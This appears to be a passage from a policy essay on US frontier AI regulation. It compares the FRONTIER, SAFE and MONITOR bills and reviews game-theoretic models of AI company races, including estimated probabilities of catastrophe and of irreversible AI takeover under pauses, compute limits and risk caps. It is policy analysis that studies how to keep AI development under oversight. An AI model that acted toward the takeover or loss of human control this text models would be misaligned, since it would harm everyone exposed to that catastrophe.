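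Developers copy each other and react to the same news, so these few companies could easily all improve their safety measures together without the law having caused it. If eight developers each had an even chance of improving, the chance that all eight would improve would be as low as 1 in 256 only if they acted independently.

A better test would compare different precautions within the same companies. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but does not require them to let outside experts test those models. If risk reporting improved much more than outside testing after January 2026, the law would be a plausible cause. If companies improved the required precautions while neglecting others, that would support the critics' claim that rules divert effort.

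The evidence so far is consistent with these laws having a small positive effect on safety measures, or none. There is little evidence that they have made those measures worse, but they are too mild for us to conclude much about stricter laws.

### The bills before Congress

Congress is considering much stricter rules. The three main proposals as of early December 2026 were the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

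| Bill | Who tests the models | What happens before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER, revised version | Independent verification organisations | The bill sets no binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| SAFE, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |
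| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The developer must wait for approval |

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed.

Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if every Democrat voted to override a presidential veto, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A strict bill would therefore need the support of either President Trump or many Republicans in Congress.

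FRONTIER is the closest to a disclosure law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size. Germer (2026) objects in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen and the checks are truly independent. Legislators could fix the record-keeping problem by requiring developers to keep logs, which would cost little compared with training a model.

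Evaluators' independence is harder to secure. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) compares private evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that gave top grades to risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis and were paid by the banks selling them. MONITOR would have the same problem if developers chose and paid their own evaluators.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned pollution auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Evaluating AI is harder than measuring pollution, but a regulator could assign and pay AI evaluators in the same way.

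The SAFE draft would put government staff inside the companies instead of using private evaluators. Its sponsors announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that it would also include civil penalties and emergency powers. Lorica doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand frontier models. This objection seems serious because AI companies can pay far more, and an agency that lacks specialists can end up relying on the employees of a company it regulates, as the aviation regulator did with Boeing. The best reply is that only a handful of companies need evaluators, so a small team of government experts would be enough.

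Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If it passed in January 2027, most would not take effect until July 2028, when the most capable models could be very different. The draft partly addresses this by letting the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give developers more reason to protect them, but because of the judgment-proof problem, it couldn't replace the draft's safety standards.

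MONITOR goes furthest towards pre-release approval. The strongest objection is that regulators have no test for dangerous AI as reliable as a drug trial. Its defenders can reply that the administration already vets some models under secret rules. A statute could at least give developers published criteria and a right to challenge a refusal in court. That is a good reason to prefer MONITOR to the present arrangement, but a weaker reason to prefer it to having no approval system.

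Only SAFE addresses how quickly AI capabilities grow. It would let CAISI limit the rate of growth or the inputs to development, and require a minimum level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could forbid a company from fully automating its AI research. Lorica questions whether anyone can define self-improving AI clearly enough to ban it, since programmers already use AI agents to improve training software. Limiting a measurable input such as computing power would avoid much of that difficulty. But developers abroad would not have to follow the limit, so its effect on safety would depend partly on how large a lead American companies had and what their rivals did with the extra time.

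## Racing between AI companies and the probability of catastrophe

AI companies that race each other may skip precautions or move faster than safety research can keep up with. Testing and disclosure rules mostly do not address this danger, but a limit on how fast AI capabilities may grow, like the one in the SAFE draft, would. Economists and game theorists have modelled such races, and a few have put a probability on catastrophe with and without a rule.

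These probabilities are judgements or model outputs rather than measurements. But the models do show which judgements matter most and when a rule that looks helpful would do harm.

### Why arriving first erodes safety

In the best-known model, *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), several teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system causes no catastrophe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

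Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *L*. Let *e* measure the enmity between them, from 0 if neither cares who wins to 1 if each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe. If the leader chooses too much safety, the other team can overtake it by choosing less. The most safety the leader can afford is

*min(1, L/e)*

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the probability of catastrophe is 80%. If the enmity were half as strong, the probability would be 60%. Two equally capable teams would both choose a safety level of zero.

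Adding a safety floor to this example shows why supporters of regulation like the model. If the law requires both teams to choose a safety level of at least 0.5, the leader can choose 0.7 and still win, because the other team can't legally cut safety far enough to overtake it. The probability of catastrophe falls from 80% to 30%. The floor makes the leader safer than the law requires, but only if it applies to every team.

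Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams makes the race more dangerous. Information about capabilities does too, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut back on safety.

### When enforcing safety lowers welfare

Regulation performs less well in the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers compete over many rounds for a large final prize and earn some ordinary revenue in each round. A careful developer pays a small cost every round. A careless one avoids that cost and works *v* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. It also loses its revenue for any round in which a regulator catches it. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

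The results depend on how long the race lasts. A race is short if the prize, divided by the number of rounds, is worth much more than a round's ordinary revenue, and long if it is worth much less.

In a short race, two careless developers finish *v* times as fast as two careful ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability *1 − p*. They would do better if both were careful whenever

*p > 1 − 1/v*

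However, a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Careful behaviour therefore spreads without a rule only if the risk is higher still:

*p > 1 − 1/(3v)*

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these limits on the probability of catastrophe are about 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, developers are careless even though they would all be better off if everyone were careful, so a rule helps. Above 0.78, they are careful without a rule. Below 0.33, the extra speed is worth the risk, so enforcing safety lowers welfare. With more than two developers, rules help over a wider range because it is more likely that at least one of them will be careless.

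In a long race where the risk of a setback is fairly low, developers may be more careful than is best for welfare. Han and colleagues find that monitoring them less would then help.

These results say little about catastrophe, because *p* is the chance of a developer's own setback and welfare means the developers' average earnings. An extension spreads the setback among everyone in the race, which leaves the limits for a short race unchanged, but it still doesn't count harm to outsiders. If each setback also did outsiders *k* times as much harm as it did the developer, the lower limit would become

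*p > (1 − 1/v) / (1 + k)*

With *k* at 99, it falls from 33% to 0.33%. The argument against enforcing safety is therefore reasonable for a product that might fail and ruin its maker, but not for one that might kill many other people.

### Whether companies can restrain themselves

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in September, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support.

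AI companies might not need a law to slow down if they all want to. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-maximising companies would restrain themselves. In the model, each company can see what the other is doing and change its own speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and when the leading company's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

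The model describes this risk with a hazard rate, which is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time. If *H* is the total, the probability of catastrophe is

*P = 1 − e^(−H)*

For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a total of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

When the hazard is low, the companies race. When it is high, racing unconditionally no longer pays and restraint can last. In between, each company races if it expects the other to race, but both can also settle into a safe pace. With a constant hazard, the two cutoffs are

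*(1 − g)(α − β)* and *(1 − g)α*

where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the companies' top speed, *α* is how fast a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is how fast its rival's progress lowers them.

Suppose *g* is one half, *α* is 20% a year and *β* is 10% a year. The companies race if the hazard is below 5% a year, and could either race or hold back if it is between 5% and 10%. They would therefore race even at a hazard just under 5% a year, which gives a 39% chance of catastrophe over ten years. These thresholds depend on the companies' profits because the companies ignore everyone else's losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies took those losses into account.

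In the middle range, a law might achieve a lot with little sacrifice from the companies. Both companies prefer the safe pace, but neither can get it by slowing down alone. A rule that made each confident the other would slow down could be enough, much as a safety floor can help a developer and a deployer keep promises to each other.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. If safety advances half as fast as capabilities can, a company that works on a new model for six months before its rival learns of it can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival reacts. In the middle range, restraint can therefore last only if companies see each other's progress soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking unreleased models.

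This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information about rivals makes races more dangerous. But in their model, teams choose a level of safety only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by reducing safety. Companies that keep watching each other can also punish cheating. Requiring companies to report their internal models is therefore more likely to help early in a race than near the end, when nobody has time to respond.

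### A speed limit compared with a safety requirement

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of rules. In its scenario, three American companies race through what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 50% of its computing power for research on more capable models and 5% for safety research, and sells the rest to customers. With this allocation, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

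In the model, danger comes both from having a powerful model in use and from training a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers from then on. An extra month of delay therefore adds a month of exposure but makes every later stage safer. Let *V* be the net fall in total hazard from one more month. A racing company accepts the delay only if

*V ≥ N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π*

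where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the effect of a month's head start on a company's chance of becoming the market leader, and *π* the share of the industry's value that goes to the leader. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, *κ* at 7.5% and *π* at one half, the right-hand side is about 8.3%.

The figure is so high because each company fears losing the lead and counts only a third of the danger it creates, since the other two companies bear the rest. Gan's "common rule" removes both problems by setting the same research share for every company, chosen to maximise their joint value. A month of delay is then worthwhile whenever *V* is at least *r*, which is 0.25%.

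The table gives the results for several rules, along with the two probabilities that Gan took from another source.

| Regime | Probability of catastrophe | Status of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 75% | Assumed |
| One company slows to the pace of the common rule | 57% | Model result |
| Every company must use 25% of its computing power for safety | 53.6% | Model result |
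| Common rule that may delay AI by at most 12 months | 47% | Model result |
| Government caps each company's risk | 40% | Assumed |
| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 5.8% | Model result |
| The same rule with a 25% safety share | 4.1% | Model result |

The safety requirement cuts the risk by more than 21 percentage points, so it doesn't backfire. But companies undo some of the benefit by raising the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 75%, much as some drivers go faster in safer cars. Gan probably exaggerates this response. A company that used 75% of its computing power for research and 25% for safety would have none left for customers, and the model leaves out the revenue the company would lose.

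The common rule does much better because it is close to a ban. It cuts research to 0.06% of computing power and lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69. A limit that politicians might pass would be closer to the version with a 12-month maximum, which lowers the risk to 47%.

If one of the three companies restrains itself, it achieves only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three, because its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five.

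Gan also removes the two causes of racing one at a time. If every company took into account all the danger its research creates for the others, the risk would fall to 33%. Perfect liability between the companies would have roughly this effect. If arriving early did not help a company become the market leader, the risk would fall to 12%.

Complete openness would slow the companies as much as the common rule would. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by racing. But in practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

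### Why the Accord would not slow the race

The White House Accord commits companies to monitoring and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI, so each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Writing the same commitments into law would make them binding but would still let each company choose its own pace.

The Accord could still make AI safer. If the audits led companies to increase their safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall to 53.6%, as in the table. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, companies would respond by racing faster, which would cancel 26–34% of the gain. Gan does not estimate how well the audits will work, so these figures are illustrations of what the Accord might achieve rather than forecasts.

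A voluntary promise to slow down would also fail in this model, because every company would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic because companies in their model can respond when a rival speeds up, while companies in Gan's choose one research share and keep it. Real companies can respond, but they can't always see what their rivals are doing. The Accord's outside auditors might help if companies let them report how fast development is going.

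### Where the 75% and the 40% come from

Gan took both assumed figures from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Daniel Kokotajlo works. The paper's most ambitious proposal would require safety cases. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would cap that risk. According to the paper, a full-speed takeoff might carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the cap might reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

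They gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about them. The 40% corresponds to capping the takeover risk from each of three companies at roughly 1% a month. Over 18 months, that gives a total hazard of 0.54, or a 42% chance of takeover. They call this risk enormously high and compare it with the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

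The 40% also determines how much delay helps in Gan's model. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, then worked out how fast safety research must progress for that to be true. The answer is that a year of it removes 64% of the danger at every later stage. A 75% risk is a total hazard of 1.39, and

*1.39 × 0.36 ≈ 0.50*

which is a 39% risk. Exposure during the pause accounts for the last percentage point. So the large benefit of the common rule rests on one group's illustrative guess about a different policy.

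Other forecasters give some support for the starting figure but not for the size of the fall. In 2025, according to Gan, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research also estimated a 75% risk for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers find median estimates of 5–10% for very bad outcomes. Neither Samotsvety nor the surveys assumed a full-speed race, so their figures should be lower than an estimate that assumes one. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* points out that such estimates also differ in what they count as doom and what period they cover.

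Gan repeated the analysis with a 25% risk at full speed. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. To accept a month of delay, racing companies still require it to add 6.9 times as much safety as the common rule requires, down from 33 times in the main case. Below a starting risk of about 12%, impatience and the danger that companies impose on each other are enough to explain all of the racing, without any fear of losing the lead.

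### When slowing down adds risk

Delay makes AI safer in Gan's model only because safety research progresses in the extra time. If that research made no progress, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure to dangerous models, and even the common rule would let companies race. Delay also helps less if the takeoff is very short, because each month is then more dangerous.

Gan also assumes that safety research is as productive on weak models as on strong ones. In 1a3orn's story about a shutdown of American AI, safety work on weaker models is useless. The AI Futures Project takes the less extreme view that time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when more capable AI could help with safety research. A fixed limit on research spending gains most of its extra time early, so if early safety work is less useful, Gan's common rule would prevent fewer catastrophes than the table suggests.

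A limit on the share of computing power used for research also becomes weaker as total computing power grows. Gan assumes that the total doubles every six months, so halving the research share from 50% to 25% extends the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22. A long pause is also dangerous because, if an international agreement left large amounts of computing power unused and then collapsed, companies could use it to make very fast progress.

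The four proposals from AI Futures Project handle these problems differently.

| Proposal | How it slows development | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary pause | Companies may use computing power only to serve customers | They can prepare training data for later |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% goes to customers and 25% to published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early |
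| Older models only | Companies may use AI in their research only if its training finished at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | Assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it | It depends on the assessors' judgement |

Regulators can't easily tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so a company could label capabilities work as safety research. The publication requirement gives companies little reason to do this, because a company that must publish its results pays for the work but shares the benefit with its competitors. But researchers may avoid using the company's best methods in work they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant.

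Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that AI can be made safer without slowing it down. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the government's ability to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. Their approach fits the fact that nobody knows how much a month of delay is worth. But a government that waits for clear evidence could act too late if the takeoff lasts only 18 months and, as Gan assumes, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

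### Less careful rivals abroad

Gan's model includes only American companies, so it doesn't address the most common objection, that China would catch up if regulation slowed them down. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. A rule that applied only in the United States could therefore add about a year of delay. The common rule would add 51 months, so it would need an international agreement.

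Let *p₀* be the risk if American companies race and stay ahead, *p₁* the risk under an American rule if they still stay ahead, and *p_f* the risk if a less careful foreign developer gets there first. If *w* is the probability that the rule lets this happen, it lowers the overall risk only when

*w < (p₀ − p₁) / (p_f − p₁)*

If the rule cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and the risk under the foreign developer is 90% (an invented figure), the rule is worthwhile unless the chance of losing the lead is above 70%. If the rule cuts the risk from 25% to 10% and the foreign risk is 60%, it is worthwhile unless that chance is above 30%. People who think AI is fairly safe in American hands therefore have more reason to worry about losing the lead than people who expect disaster either way.

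Racing might not protect the United States' lead over China, because American companies can't yet keep their models safe from thieves working for a foreign government. China might get the most powerful models almost as soon as they exist. AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead at the most dangerous stage. This depends on companies fixing their security during the delay, which a rule about speed alone would not require.

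The alternative is an agreement with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that regulation might stop a race within one country but is hard to achieve between countries, and that racing would make cooperation on safety research harder. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains why the AI Futures Project thinks China might still agree. China shares some of these fears, and because it is behind, it would gain from an enforced tie. Neither side would have to trust the other, because they would jointly control the supply of new chips and know where all the existing ones were. Kokotajlo presents the plan as a proposal, not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of a podcast interview with him.

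### Concentrated power and government misuse

In the racing models, having fewer companies lowers the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's main case, a licensing system that drove out one of three racing companies would cut the risk from 75% to 53%. But fewer companies would then control the most powerful technology, and the model doesn't count that as a harm. It assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, although that is when whoever controls the AI would have the most power to abuse.

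Rules also differ in how easily a government can misuse them. A minimum share of computing power applies equally to every company, and auditors can check compliance against records. A risk cap depends on assessors' opinions, so officials who dislike a company could pressure the assessors to punish it, and nobody could prove that the judgement was biased. AI Futures Project considers the cap the best rule if the government runs it well, but also the most vulnerable to malice and incompetence. The export-control order against Anthropic in June shows that a government can single out one company.

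Ngo argued that the amount of added misuse risk that would cancel out a rule's benefit depends on the starting risk. Cutting the risk from 75% to 40% removes 35 percentage points, so the rule would still reduce the total risk if misuse added 20. The same proportional cut in hazard would lower a 25% risk to 10%, and a 5% risk to about 2%. Someone who puts the starting risk at 5% should therefore oppose the rule if they think misuse would add more than about 3 percentage points.

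### Lives lost to delay

If advanced AI would cure diseases, slowing it down means more people die before the cures arrive. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose that AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. A one-year pause then saves lives on net among people alive today if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points.

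Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause would reduce the risk by at least ten percentage points, which is about 14 times this threshold. Even if the total risk is about 10%, as Barnett thought, the pause would need to remove only a fourteenth of it. The two could therefore disagree about how much a pause would help and still both support one, unless Barnett thought that a year would achieve almost nothing or that the pause would create new dangers.

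Assuming that AI would prevent every death gives the highest possible estimate of the deaths caused by delay. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths in its first year, the threshold would fall to 0.07 percentage points. People who also care about future generations would accept an even longer delay, because a pause would only make those generations wait, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would prevent them from existing.

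On the same generous assumption, the common rule's 51 extra months would lead to the deaths of about 3% of the population. In Gan's model, the delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by 69 percentage points in the main case and 21 in the lower-risk case. Even the last month of delay is justified in the main case, because it lowers the risk by about 0.24 points while about 0.06% of people die. A government that weighed only these deaths against the risk would delay AI even longer than Gan's companies, which stop delaying sooner because they discount future profits by 3% a year.

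The calculation favours delay only if safety research reduces the risk enough during that time. If a year of research removed 1% of a 10% risk, instead of the 64% of later danger that Gan assumes, the pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points and could lead to the deaths of 0.7% of the population.
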